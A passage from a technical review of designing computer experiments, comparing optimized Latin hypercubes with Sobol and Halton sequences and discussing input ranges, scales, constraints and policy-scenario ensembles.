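| Centred discrepancy, C² | 0.0194 | 0.0127 | 0.0111 |
| Wrap-around discrepancy, W² | 0.0255 | 0.0229 | 0.0229 |
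| MaxPro, ψ | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The diagonal design scores worst on every criterion. In both the tilted and balanced designs, the closest runs are as far apart as a five-run Latin hypercube allows, so a search that maximizes only this distance could return either. The tilted design still has a correlation of 0.5, so maximizing the smallest distance does not by itself remove correlation. Morris and Mitchell's full definition of a maximin design breaks such ties by choosing the design with fewer pairs of runs at the smallest distance, which here is the balanced design. The φ₅ criterion also favours the balanced design.

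The wrap-around discrepancy, W², is also the same for both designs. Mirroring the tilted design top to bottom and moving it up two slices, with points that leave at the top re-entering at the bottom, produces the balanced design, and neither step changes W². Real inputs do not wrap around, however, so distances to the corners still matter. In the tilted design, the corner with low input 1 and high input 2 is about 2.5 slices from the nearest run, while in the balanced design every corner is within 1.6 slices of a run.

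Criteria agree less for larger designs. He et al. generated 1,000 random Latin hypercubes with 100 runs and four inputs and found a correlation of only 0.08 between wrap-around discrepancy and a wrap-around version of MaxPro. In *A new criterion based on Kullback-Leibler information for space filling designs*, Jourdan and Franco (2009) built designs to bring the distribution of points close to uniform. The designs did very well on distance measures but not on discrepancy, which is also meant to measure uniformity.

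### Searching by swaps

A computer can easily check all 120 pairings of a five-run design with two inputs, but with 50 runs and five inputs the number of different designs has more than 250 digits (own arithmetic). Picking the best of a thousand random ones is easy but inefficient, so most programs improve a single design step by step:

1. Generate a random Latin hypercube and compute the criterion.
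2. Choose one input and two runs at random, and swap the two runs' values of that input. Every slice still holds one point.
3. Recompute the criterion.
4. Keep the new design if it is better. If it is worse, keep it with probability exp(−(new value − old value)/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
5. Lower T gradually, repeat from step 2, and return the best design found along the way.

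This method, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse design because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Swapping the first two entries of the tilted design gives the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 and lowers φ₅ from 0.631 to 0.6119. Every swap from there raises φ₅, so a search that accepts only improvements stops. The balanced design is at least three more swaps away and has a lower φ₅, 0.6112, and a correlation of 0 instead of 0.3 (own arithmetic).

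Enhanced stochastic evolution, which Jin, Chen and Sudjianto published in 2005, also swaps entries and sometimes accepts worse designs. At each step it generates a batch of candidates from the current design. It raises or lowers its temperature according to how many changes it has recently accepted.

Damblin and colleagues compared the two methods on designs with 50 runs and five inputs, starting from 30 different Latin hypercubes. The evolutionary method usually needed about 15,000 swaps to raise the smallest distance above 0.5. Simulated annealing was slower when they set it to reach equally good final designs. Both methods needed about 350,000 swaps to get above 0.56, more than 20 times the evolutionary method's earlier count.

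The amount of computation per swap depends on the program. With n runs and d inputs, computing any of the main pairwise criteria from scratch takes a number of operations proportional to n²d, or about 10 million for 1,000 runs and ten inputs. A swap changes only two runs, so for most criteria a program can update the old value in about nd operations, or 10,000 in this example. He and colleagues found that several popular R packages do not use this shortcut. In their own searches, 100,000 swaps were not enough to reach a best design, either with 100 runs and four inputs or with 1,000 runs and ten inputs.

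They propose searching only among lattices, designs in which each input moves forward by a fixed number of slices from one run to the next and wraps around at the end. The tilted and balanced designs are both lattices, since input 2 moves forward by two slices in one and three in the other. When distances also wrap around, every point in a lattice has the same pattern of neighbours, so a program needs to examine only one point. The search settled after about 500 steps for 100 runs and 5,000 steps for 1,000 runs. With 100 runs or more, the lattices usually scored better than the designs found by the unrestricted search. They also gave the lowest errors when He and colleagues estimated the means of four test functions with 3 to 12 inputs.

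### What the comparisons found

Damblin and colleagues tested how well optimized designs cover pairs of inputs. They used 100 runs, varied the number of inputs from 2 to 54, optimized five Latin hypercubes for each number of inputs, and measured the discrepancy of every two-input projection. Designs optimized for centred discrepancy covered the typical pair better than random Latin hypercubes, even with 54 inputs. Maximin designs lost this advantage above about ten inputs. The maximin criterion keeps runs far apart in the full input space, but when that space has many dimensions, two distant runs can still nearly coincide on any particular pair of inputs.

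The ranking was different in the full space. Damblin and colleagues connected the runs of each design by the shortest possible tree and looked for long branches of similar length, a sign of evenly spread points. Maximin designs came first, followed by those optimized for centred discrepancy, those optimized for wrap-around discrepancy, and random Latin hypercubes. The researchers recommended centred discrepancy because it did well on both tests. They acknowledged that many of their searches had not finished, though this is also common in practice.

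The purpose of good coverage is accurate prediction, which Deng and colleagues tested directly. They fitted Gaussian processes to 81, 162 and 256 runs of a function that gives the position of a robot arm, repeating each test 50 times. With the smaller designs, maximin Latin hypercubes gave the largest errors. With the larger ones, uniform projection designs, which minimise the average centred discrepancy over all pairs of inputs, gave the most accurate predictions, and designs based on orthogonal arrays gave the least accurate. On four other functions, with three to nine inputs and 50 to 300 runs, no criterion consistently gave the most accurate predictions.

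Maximin designs may have done poorly because they lack pairs of runs that lie close together. Such pairs help analysts fitting a Gaussian process estimate how quickly the correlation between outputs fades with distance. Deng and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which random designs gave better estimates of these correlations than maximin Latin hypercubes did.

Deng and colleagues found that the choice among good criteria matters little, but they did not test ordinary random Latin hypercubes, so their results do not show how much optimization itself helps. Damblin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found smaller average errors with discrepancy-optimized designs than with random ones. They also describe a nuclear safety study with 31 inputs and 300 runs, in which a surrogate fitted to an optimized design explained 87% of the variability in the output. That study had no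 random design for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the optimization.

### When optimization pays

Optimization is most useful when each run takes minutes or hours, the analyst can make at most a few hundred runs, and the results will be used to fit a surrogate. A random design of that size has a real risk of pairing input values badly, and replacing it after the runs have finished requires another set of slow runs. Deng and colleagues needed 4,417 seconds on a laptop to generate 100 maximin designs with 300 runs and nine inputs, or about 44 seconds each. A uniform projection design of the same size took little more than one second. Either time is negligible if the model takes an hour per run, but if it takes one second, generating a single maximin design takes as long as about 44 runs.

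The case for optimizing is much weaker for an ensemble of tens of thousands of fast runs. Comparing every pair of runs in a 50,000-run design takes 1.25 billion comparisons, and the correlation between two randomly ordered columns is typically only about 0.004 (own arithmetic). Vořechovský and Mašek, who develop optimization criteria themselves, think moderately optimized samples are good enough for most engineering problems, provided they contain no obvious clusters. At this scale a random Latin hypercube is usually sufficient. An analyst who suspects that outcomes depend on particular combinations of two or three inputs can instead use an orthogonal-array-based design, which guarantees coverage of those combinations without a search.

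## Low-discrepancy sequences compared with Latin hypercubes

A low-discrepancy sequence is a fixed, infinite list of points that stay evenly spread over the cube as more of them are used. The analyst runs the model at the first N points and can continue down the list later. The two best-known examples come from John Halton (1960) and Ilya Sobol' (1967). Statisticians call the use of such points to estimate averages quasi-Monte Carlo. Unlike a Latin hypercube, a sequence does not require the analyst to fix the number of runs in advance, and a good one covers both single inputs and combinations of inputs evenly, although its coverage of combinations weakens as the number of inputs grows.

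### Star discrepancy and the error bound

Take a box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at t = (t₁, …, t_d). If the points were perfectly even, the share of them in the box would equal its volume. The star discrepancy is the largest departure from this over all such boxes:

D*(N) = max over t of | (points in the box)/N − t₁t₂…t_d |.

The centred and wrap-around discrepancies used to optimize Latin hypercubes average deviations from uniformity over boxes, whereas the star discrepancy, D*(N), is the largest deviation in any box. For the first N points of a low-discrepancy sequence in d dimensions, D*(N) is at most a constant times (ln N)^d / N. For independent random points, it shrinks only at a rate of about 1/√N.

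The Koksma-Hlawka inequality connects discrepancy to the error of an estimated average:

|average over the N runs − true mean| ≤ V(f) · D*(N).

V(f) is the Hardy–Krause variation of the model's output f, which measures how much the output rises and falls across the cube. For a smooth output with one input, it is the integral of |f′(x)|. The first factor depends only on the model, and the second depends only on the design.

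The inequality is of little direct use for an exploratory ensemble. Both factors are very hard to compute. If the output is either success or failure and the boundary between them runs at a slant to the axes, V(f) is infinite, so the inequality gives no bound.

### Constructing the first points by hand

The van der Corput sequence is the simplest low-discrepancy sequence and has one input. Reversing the binary digits of i and putting them after the point gives the position of run i. For run 6, 110 becomes 0.011, or 3/8. Halton's sequence extends this to several inputs by using a different prime base for each, starting with 2 for the first input, 3 for the second, and then 5, 7, 11 and so on. In base 3, 6 is written 20, which becomes 0.02, so the second input of run 6 is 2/9.

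The table gives the first eight points of a two-input Halton sequence and the second coordinate of a Sobol sequence (own calculations). The first coordinate is the same in both sequences.

| Run | Binary | Input 1 (both) | Input 2 (Halton) | Input 2 (Sobol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 011 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 5/8 |
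| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 3/8 |
| 7 | 111 | 7/8 | 5/9 | 7/8 |

The eight values of input 1 have a star discrepancy of 1/8. The function f(x) = x² has a variation V(f) of 1, so the error of the estimated mean is at most 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. The eight runs give a mean of 0.273, and the true mean is 0.333, so the actual error is 0.060 (own arithmetic).

Each new Halton point falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Any six consecutive runs put exactly one point in each cell of a grid that divides input 1 into halves and input 2 into thirds. But with eight inputs, the corresponding grid has about 9.7 million cells (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19, own arithmetic).

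### Sobol sequences and powers of two

Sobol avoided the growing bases by using base 2 for every input. Fixed sets of binary fractions, called direction numbers, reorder the van der Corput points differently for each input. In the table, the direction numbers of the second input are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8. The program writes the run number in binary and adds, without carrying, the direction numbers that correspond to its 1s, counting from the right. Run 6 is 110 in binary, so the program adds the second and third direction numbers, 0.110 and 0.101, to get a coordinate of 0.011, or 3/8.

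Elementary intervals, the boxes made by repeatedly halving the input ranges, show how balanced these points are. Each box of volume 1/8 should contain one of eight points. With two inputs, boxes of that volume come in four shapes (1 × 1/8, 1/2 × 1/4, 1/4 × 1/2 and 1/8 × 1), with eight boxes of each shape. The eight Sobol points in the table put exactly one point in each of these 32 boxes. An eight-point Latin hypercube guarantees this only for the 16 boxes that are 1 × 1/8 or 1/8 × 1.

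Mathematicians call a set of 2^m points in d dimensions a (t, m, d)-net in base 2 if every elementary interval of volume 2^(t−m) contains exactly 2^t of them. A smaller t means finer balance. The ideal is t = 0, but the smallest achievable t rises with the number of inputs. Every successive block of 2^m Sobol points is a net if m is at least t, and two neighbouring blocks of the right size together form a larger net. An analyst can therefore double the number of runs without moving the existing points.

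With well-chosen direction numbers, a Sobol sequence also has what Sobol called Property A, meaning that each block of 2^d points puts one point in every sub-box formed by cutting each of the d inputs' ranges in half. For eight inputs that takes 256 runs, whereas 256 independent random points would leave about 94 of the 256 sub-boxes empty. Guaranteeing a point in smaller regions takes far more runs. In the runaway-growth example, the largest elementary cube that fits inside the region where all three inputs are in their top tenth has sides of 1/16. Even a perfectly balanced net therefore needs 4,096 runs to guarantee a point in that region (own arithmetic), while the orthogonal-array design described earlier needs 1,331.

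These guarantees apply to blocks of 2^m points, so they cover a sample of 1,024 but not one of 1,000. Owen (2020), in *On dropping the first Sobol' point*, warns that 1,000 Sobol' points may well be less accurate than 512. The Halton sequence has few if any especially good sizes, so it is easier to use when the number of runs can't be a power of two.

### Scrambling

Because a Sobol sequence is deterministic, repeating the calculation gives the same answer and no indication of the error. Owen solved this in the 1990s with the nested uniform scramble. For each input, a program randomly decides, with equal probability, whether to swap the lower and upper halves of the range, moving the points with them. It then decides separately for each half whether to swap its two quarters, and continues at finer scales. Elementary intervals change places only with others of the same shape, so the points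 stay evenly balanced across them. Each scrambled point, considered alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cube.

An average computed from scrambled points is therefore unbiased, and a few independent scrambles are enough to estimate its error. Scrambling also improves accuracy. For sufficiently smooth functions, the typical error falls at the rate n^(−3/2) (ln n)^((d−1)/2), compared with n^(−1/2) for random points. For any output with finite variance, the typical error is at most a multiple of the random-sampling error. This multiple can be large when there are many inputs, but it does not grow with the number of runs. SciPy uses a scramble due to Jiří Matoušek that takes less computation.

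### Why the first point should stay

The first point of an unscrambled Sobol sequence is the origin, where every input takes its lowest value. Many analysts skip it, often because they convert the coordinates to a normal distribution, which turns 0 into minus infinity. Skipping the origin breaks the balance of the design. In Owen's two-input example, each of 80 elementary intervals contains exactly one of the first 16 points. Replacing the origin with the 17th point, (1/32, 17/32), leaves the square in the lower left corner empty and puts two points in one of the squares above it.

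The effect on an average follows from one line of algebra. If x₁ is the first point and xₙ₊₁ the replacement, then

new estimate = old estimate + (f(xₙ₊₁) − f(x₁))/n.

Dropping the first point adds an error term that shrinks as 1/n. If the original error shrinks as n^(−3/2), the added term eventually dominates, and the estimate is worse by a factor that grows as √n. Owen confirmed this on a sum of exponentials, using 32 to 16,384 runs. The errors closely followed n^(−3/2) with the first point and 1/n without it. Dropping the point also clearly increased the error on a ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Scrambling is the better remedy because it moves the first point off the corner.

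Replacing one run changes the share of failures by at most 1/n, or about 0.1 percentage points with 1,024 runs (own arithmetic), which is usually less than the share's sampling error.

Taking every second point can do much more harm. In the table, runs 0, 2, 4 and 6 all have values of input 1 below 1/2. An analyst who sends the even runs to one computer and the odd runs to another loses half of that input's range if either machine fails. Consecutive blocks of 2^m runs are safe to send to separate machines.

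### Many inputs and effective dimension

For ten inputs and 1,000 runs, the bound (ln N)^d / N is about 250,000, which is uninformative because a discrepancy can't exceed 1. The bound rises with more runs until N reaches e^10, about 22,000, and drops below 1 only at about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs (own arithmetic).

Discrepancy measures become less useful in many dimensions. Roy (2026), in *LAT*, calculates that with 30 inputs and up to 79 runs, placing every run at the centre of the cube gives a better centred discrepancy than spreading them at random. Lin and Tang consider it almost hopeless to cover an entire high-dimensional space well with a limited number of runs.

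Sequences nevertheless often work with dozens or hundreds of inputs, because few models use all their inputs in complicated combinations. The usual explanation extends Stein's split of the output into single-input effects and a remainder. The remainder divides further into one term for each pair of inputs, one for each triple and so on, and the variances of all the terms add up to the variance of the output. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* uses this split to define two kinds of effective dimension:

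- In the truncation sense, it is the smallest number k such that the first k inputs, with all their interactions, account for at least 99% of the variance.
- In the superposition sense, it is the smallest number k such that terms with at most k inputs each account for at least 99% of the variance.

The 99% threshold is a convention. In the runaway-growth example, the interaction of all three inputs accounts for 73% of the variance (own arithmetic). Both effective dimensions are therefore 3, no matter how many other inputs the model has, as long as the three that matter are listed first.

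The order of the inputs matters because low-discrepancy sequences cover some pairs of inputs badly, often those late in the list. Inputs 29 and 30 of a Halton sequence use bases 109 and 113, so their coordinates in the first 109 runs are i/109 and i/113, which lie on a straight line. A study with 30 inputs and 100 unscrambled Halton runs would have a correlation of exactly 1 between its last two inputs (own arithmetic). Randomly permuting the digits breaks up these lines.

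Sobol sequences have subtler defects. For each input, a fixed subset of the binary digits of the run number determines whether a run falls in the upper or lower half of the range. That subset always includes the last digit, so the first 16 runs, which have four-digit numbers, allow only eight subsets. With ten inputs, at least two must share a subset. Those two inputs are then either both low or both high in all 16 runs, which leaves half of the square they span empty (own arithmetic). Scrambling does not fix this, because it moves each half as a whole. Adding runs does fix it if the direction numbers are good, although similar gaps can persist at finer scales. In 2008 Stephen Joe and Frances Kuo published direction numbers chosen to improve the coverage of pairs.

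The standard remedy is to use the earliest coordinates for the inputs thought most important. This requires some idea of which inputs matter most, from expert judgement or a small pilot ensemble. A Latin hypercube treats all inputs alike, so their order makes no difference.

### The comparison by Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli

*Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* compares random sampling, ordinary Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences on functions whose exact averages are known. It sorts the functions into three types. Type A functions have a few dominant inputs. Type B functions have inputs of roughly equal importance and only weak or low-order interactions. Type C functions also have inputs of roughly equal importance, but with strong high-order interactions.

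They repeated each estimate 50 times and fitted the typical error to c · N^(−α), where N is the number of runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs if α is 0.5, but only twice as many if α is 1.

| Type | Function | Inputs | α, random | α, Latin hypercube | α, Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alternating sum of products | 360 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| A | Product with two dominant inputs | 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
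| B | Product of nearly constant linear factors | 30 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| B | Same | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| B | Product of d-th roots | 30 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| B | Same | 100 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| C | Product of V-shaped factors | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C | Product of all inputs | 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Estimates from Sobol points converged fastest in every case. On the 360-input function, a single series of Sobol estimates settled near the true value after about 16 runs, compared with about 512 for the other two methods. Effective dimension evidently mattered more than the number of inputs, since Sobol points did much better on that function than on the ten-input type C functions.

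For type B models, Latin hypercubes had smaller errors than Sobol points at small sample sizes, with both 30 and 100 inputs. With 30 inputs, Sobol points became more accurate only beyond about 1,000 runs. The researchers considered type B uncommon in practice, because most models have a few important inputs and many unimportant ones. They therefore considered Sobol sequences the safer choice for a model whose type is unknown.

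Both type A functions favoured the sequences by placing the influential inputs first, where Sobol points are best. An analyst with an unfamiliar model may not know which inputs to put first. The comparison also left out optimized Latin hypercubes, which took too much computation to construct at the sample sizes involved.

### What happens at 1,000 runs

Roy repeated much of this comparison with scrambled sequences and also tested sample sizes between powers of two. The table shows typical errors over 99 repetitions, in units of 0.0001. The columns for random, Latin hypercube and Halton points use 1,000 runs.

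| Function | Random | Latin hypercube | Halton | Sobol, 1,000 | Sobol, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 5 inputs | 130 | 33 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Type B, 5 inputs | 47 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.74 | 0.094 |
| Sum of single-input effects, 5 inputs | 340 | 0.37 | 22 | 4.1 | 0.46 |
| Pure three-way interaction, 3 inputs | 40 | 39 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

Using 1,000 Sobol points instead of 1,024 made the errors three to nine times larger. If the error falls as n^(−3/2), going from 512 to 1,024 runs reduces it by a factor of only 2.8, so Owen's warning about 1,000 runs is realistic (own arithmetic). Even so, the 1,000 Sobol points were clearly more accurate than the Latin hypercube on three of the four functions. On the sum, where only the coverage of single inputs matters, the Latin hypercube was 11 times more accurate than the 1,000 Sobol points and about as accurate as the full 1,024.

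Results were similar for five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs. On a formula for water flow through a borehole, 1,024 Sobol points reduced the variance of the estimated mean about 41,000-fold compared with random sampling. The reduction was about 1,300-fold with 1,000 Sobol points and 31-fold with a Latin hypercube of 1,000 points. But for the position of a robot arm, which depends jointly on all eight inputs, no method tested at about 1,000 runs reduced the variance more than sevenfold.

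Roy's proposal, LAT, cuts the cube into N boxes of equal volume, puts one point in each, and arranges the points to form a Latin hypercube as well. Its accuracy does not depend on N being a power of two. It beat ordinary Latin hypercubes on functions with interactions, though the advantage faded with many inputs. At 1,000 runs, the incomplete Sobol set still had the smallest error on four of the five engineering formulas. Adding one run to a LAT design moves all its points, so an analyst can extend it only by subdividing its boxes.

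Roy also tested an output that jumps from 1 to 0 across a slanted plane, much like the success-or-failure outputs of an exploratory study. On this output, the scrambled sequences lost most of their advantage, and their errors were within a factor of 1.35 of LAT's. Their large gains on the borehole formula depend on its smoothness, which outputs with a failure threshold lack.

### Sequences built to leave no large holes

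A design can estimate an average accurately even when it leaves a large hole, so the fill distance is the more relevant measure for fitting a surrogate. In *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings*, Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas (2021) looked for sequences that keep this distance small at every sample size, so that an analyst can stop at any point.

The simplest such method, the coffee-house design, places each new point as far as possible from all earlier ones, as customers choose tables in a café. Its fill distance is at most twice the best possible. Suppose that after n points the fill distance is r. The next point goes to the location farthest from any existing point, and all n + 1 points are then at least r apart. In any other n-point design, at least two of these n + 1 locations share the same nearest design point. Since they are at least r apart, one of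 them is at least r/2 from that design point, so no n-point design can have a fill distance below r/2.

In practice, this method puts too many points on the boundary. When the researchers included the corners of a ten-input cube among the candidate locations, the method chose corners throughout the first 200 points. They also tested variants that keep points away from the boundary, and a new method that adds points one at a time, each chosen to most improve the distribution of distances from locations in the cube to their nearest run. In ten dimensions, with 10 to 200 points, the new method had a smaller fill distance than Halton and Sobol sequences. The distance within which 99% of locations have a run, which is less sensitive to a few extreme locations, was also smaller.

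The fill distance is a questionable measure of coverage here because the worst-covered location was always one of the cube's 1,024 corners. The 99% measure is stronger evidence that the new points also cover the interior better. Choosing 200 points took eight seconds, compared with less than one second for the coffee-house variants, but the difference is negligible when each model run is slow. The researchers measured only distances, so their results do not show whether the new designs give more accurate averages or surrogates.

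### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst will do with the runs. Variance-based sensitivity indices, which give the share of the output's variance due to each input or group of inputs, are calculated from averages, so they benefit from Sobol points. For d inputs, the usual scheme needs N(d + 2) runs, or 10,240 when d = 8 and N = 1,024, and uses a sequence with 2d coordinates.

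The evidence is weakest for rule search with algorithms such as PRIM, because none of these comparisons tested how well an algorithm recovers known rules from different designs. Roy's result for the slanted plane suggests that the choice of design matters less for rule search than for averaging smooth functions.

| Task | Reasonable first choice | Reason | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding runs in stages | Scrambled Sobol, doubling the total each time | Old and new runs together form a balanced net | Keep the first point. If the total can't be a power of two, consider scrambled Halton |
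| Many inert inputs | Scrambled Sobol with the likely important inputs first | Early coordinates cover combinations well | With no idea which inputs matter, use a Latin hypercube, which treats all of them alike |
| Variance-based sensitivity indices | Scrambled Sobol, with N a power of two | The indices are built from averages | Gains shrink when high-order interactions dominate |
| Surrogate fitting with a few hundred slow runs | Optimized Latin hypercube | Avoids clusters and covers the chosen projections | If the number of runs is undecided, use an incremental covering design |
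| Rule search | Latin hypercube or scrambled Sobol of the same size | A sharp boundary removes most of the difference | If particular three-way combinations matter, use a Latin hypercube based on an orthogonal array |

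## Choosing ranges, scales, constraints and the number of runs

Before sampling, the analyst decides which inputs to vary, their ranges and scales, which combinations to exclude, and how many runs to make. The sampler then spreads that many points evenly over the resulting space, so these decisions can affect the conclusions more than the choice between a Latin hypercube and a Sobol sequence.

Quinn and colleagues tested this on drought in the Upper Colorado River Basin, in a study that Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, described in November 2020. They modelled shortages for hundreds of water rights holders under four designs. Some designs centred on the past century's conditions, while others drew on climate projections or reconstructions of ancient river flows. The distribution of shortages among users and the factors that seemed most worth monitoring differed starkly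 between designs.

*Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling* (Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan, 2018) reviewed how exploratory studies make these decisions and found that few explain them. It assumed that design affects the results and left measuring the effect to future work. *An agent-monitored framework for the output-oriented design of experiments in exploratory modelling* (2018), by the same researchers, reported that results are sensitive to where the analyst sets the limits of the input space, and used an illustrative example to show how a model's outputs can help set them.

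### Setting the ranges

Ranges usually come from measurements, published estimates, expert judgement or physical limits. JGCRI's *Experimental Design* is a guide for users of the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates the world's energy, land, water and climate systems together. It suggests using either the most extreme or the most common bounds in the literature. Published estimates may share assumptions, and experts often give ranges that are too narrow, so analysts may widen a range.

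*Open exploration*, a tutorial for the Python library EMA Workbench, shows how a narrow range can hide good outcomes. It contains 5,000 runs of the lake problem, in which the phosphorus loss rate varies from 0.1 to 0.45. Pollution stayed below a chosen limit in 510 runs, and 405 of these had a loss rate above 0.36 and a sediment input above 3.49. Capping the loss rate at 0.36 would have excluded all 405 and reduced the share of runs below the limit from 10% to less than 3% (own arithmetic). The analyst might then have concluded that the lake was almost certain to become polluted.

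Wide ranges have drawbacks too. Doubling the range of each of five inputs makes the input space 32 times larger, so only about 31 of 1,000 runs fall within the original ranges (own arithmetic). Moallemi and colleagues add that an overly wide space can produce conclusions too varied to be useful.

Some analysts use evidence about the outputs to narrow the input space. In generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), a method from hydrology, the analyst compares the model's output for each combination of inputs with observations and keeps every combination given a likelihood above zero. Its developers, Keith Beven and Andrew Binley, objected to finding one best-fitting combination and putting bounds around it, because a distant combination may fit the data just as well.

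Some inputs, such as electricity demand over 20 years, change over time, so an analyst can't give them a single range. The analyst can instead describe the input's curve with a formula and vary the numbers in that formula, such as the effects of economic growth and price on demand.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a linear scale, equal distances in the unit cube represent equal differences in the input. On a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios:

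u = (log x − log a) / (log b − log a), or equivalently x = a(b/a)^u.

The choice of scale matters most when an input spans several orders of magnitude, such as from 0.01 to 100. On a linear scale, a Latin hypercube of 1,000 runs places only about 10 runs below 1, although that part of the range covers two of the four orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, it places 500 there. If a policy fails whenever the input exceeds 50, it fails in 50% of the runs in the linear design and 7.5% in the logarithmic design (own arithmetic). The scale therefore works like a probability weight, even if the analyst did not intend to assign one.

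A similar problem arises when an input has two natural forms. An annual growth rate between 1% and 10% can also be written as its reciprocal, a time between 10 and 100 years. Sampling the rate evenly puts 11% of runs below 2% growth, while sampling the time evenly puts 56% there. Sampling either one evenly on a logarithmic scale puts 30% there (own arithmetic).

A logarithmic scale suits an input when doubling it has about the same effect from any starting value, as is common for rate constants in chemistry and biology. In *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008) took logarithms of all four inputs to a yeast cell model before rescaling them to the unit cube. A logarithmic range cannot include zero, so the analyst must choose a small positive minimum or treat zero as a separate category.

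### Categories and competing model structures

Some inputs have no intermediate values. Holmes, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning*, varied 12 GCAM inputs that an earlier study had set only to high or low. They made nine continuous but kept two settings for each of the other three, because those switch whole input files on or off.

An analyst can include a categorical input with k options in a Latin hypercube by dividing one axis into k equal parts. If the number of runs is a multiple of k, every option gets the same number of runs. Distances along that axis are meaningless because option 1 is no more similar to option 2 than to option 3. An optimized design that uses these distances may spread the other inputs badly within each option. A sliced Latin hypercube avoids this by giving each option a batch of runs that covers the continuous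 inputs evenly.

Choices between versions of a disputed equation, or between rival models, are categories of this kind. *Evaluating the economic impact of water scarcity in a changing world* (Dolan, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2021) uses five climate models as the five settings of one input. Giving each option the same number of runs is not neutral, because two nearly identical models together get twice the influence of one. *Uncertainty-informed selection of CMIP6 Earth System Model subsets* describes how to choose a few climate models for such ensembles while preserving the range of the full collection.

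Each added category also leaves fewer runs for each combination of categories. The three two-option inputs that Holmes and colleagues kept have eight combinations, so each combination gets about 512 of the 4,096 runs to cover nine continuous inputs (own arithmetic).

### Correlated and impossible combinations

A plain space-filling design treats the inputs as independent, but two inputs may tend to rise together, or some combinations may be impossible, such as a minimum price above the maximum price.

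Analysts usually handle correlated inputs with the reordering method of Iman and Conover. The analyst generates a table of random scores with the desired correlations, then rearranges the sampled values of each input to follow the rank order of the matching column of scores. Every slice of a Latin hypercube still holds one point, because only the pairing changes. But the reordering is meant to leave parts of the space empty. With two uncorrelated inputs and 1,000 runs, about ten runs combine a value in the top tenth of the first input with one in the bottom tenth of the second. With a rank correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, there will almost never be any (own arithmetic). If the correlation merely reflects past conditions, the design excludes futures in which it breaks down. An analyst who doubts the correlation can repeat the study without it.

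Reordering makes impossible combinations rarer, while rejection rules them out by discarding every point that breaks a constraint. The remaining points are spread evenly over the permitted region, but a Latin hypercube no longer has exactly one point in each slice, and a Sobol sequence loses its balance. Rejection also discards most of the points when constraints are tight. If three inputs must be in ascending order, one point in six is kept, but with eight inputs only one in 40,320 is (own arithmetic).

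Reparameterization avoids the waste by building the constraint into the inputs. If x₁ must not exceed x₂, the analyst can sample u₁ and u₂ from the full square and set

x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₁ + (1 − u₁)u₂.

Every point is then valid, but the points are no longer evenly spread. A tenth of them have x₁ above 0.9, although that corner makes up only 1% of the permitted triangle. Using x₁ = 1 − √(1 − u₁) and x₂ = x₁ + (1 − x₁)u₂ restores the even spread (own derivation). The mapping still changes the distances between points, so a design optimized for distance in the square may not be optimal in the triangle.

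Analysts sometimes knowingly keep an inconsistency. In every scenario, Dolan and colleagues used river flows calculated for the same medium path of greenhouse gas concentrations, although emissions differed between scenarios. They argued that differences between climate models create at least as much uncertainty about water as differences between emission paths.

Crashed runs remove points from the design, as rejection does, but the analyst doesn't choose which ones. Dolan and colleagues obtained usable results from 2,876 of 3,000 scenarios. In a study of Arctic sea ice that Loeppky and colleagues re-examined, 12 of 81 runs failed to converge. Analysts should check where in the input space the failed runs lie, because models often fail at extreme inputs, where the most interesting outcomes may be.

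### Crossing scenarios with policies

In the EMA Workbench tutorial, a scenario is one set of values for the uncertain inputs, and a policy is one set of values for the levers. The program generates 1,000 scenarios and five policies and runs every policy in every scenario, for a total of 5,000 runs.

Using the same scenarios for every policy lets analysts calculate regret, which compares policies within one future. It also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose policy A fails in 30% of futures and policy B in 25%, and B fails only where A does. With a separate random set of 1,000 futures for each policy, the 5-percentage-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. With one shared set, the standard error is 0.7 points (own arithmetic).

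However, the extra runs do not improve coverage of the uncertainties. In the tutorial, 510 runs succeed in total, 405 of them in the region described above. Both counts are multiples of five, as expected if each scenario succeeded or failed under all five policies alike, and the policy also ranks as having almost no influence on pollution. If so, the 5,000 runs contain only 1,000 independent observations about the lake. Five policies are also far too few to explore the five levers that define them, so an analyst who wants to find good policies, rather than just compare a few, needs a larger sample of levers or an optimizer.

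### Repeating runs of a random model

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so repeating a run is pointless. Many agent-based models, which simulate individuals, include chance events and can give different outputs from the same inputs. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) therefore assess how much outcomes vary, as well as which inputs dominate, before fitting surrogates to a predator-prey model.

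How often to repeat each run depends on the question. If σ_b² is the variance between the average outputs at different input points and σ_w² is the average variance between repeats at the same point, the mean estimated from n random points with r repeats each has the variance

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nr).

For a fixed total of nr runs, this is smallest when r = 1. Running the model at a new input point is then more useful than repeating an old one, because it helps average out both kinds of variation.

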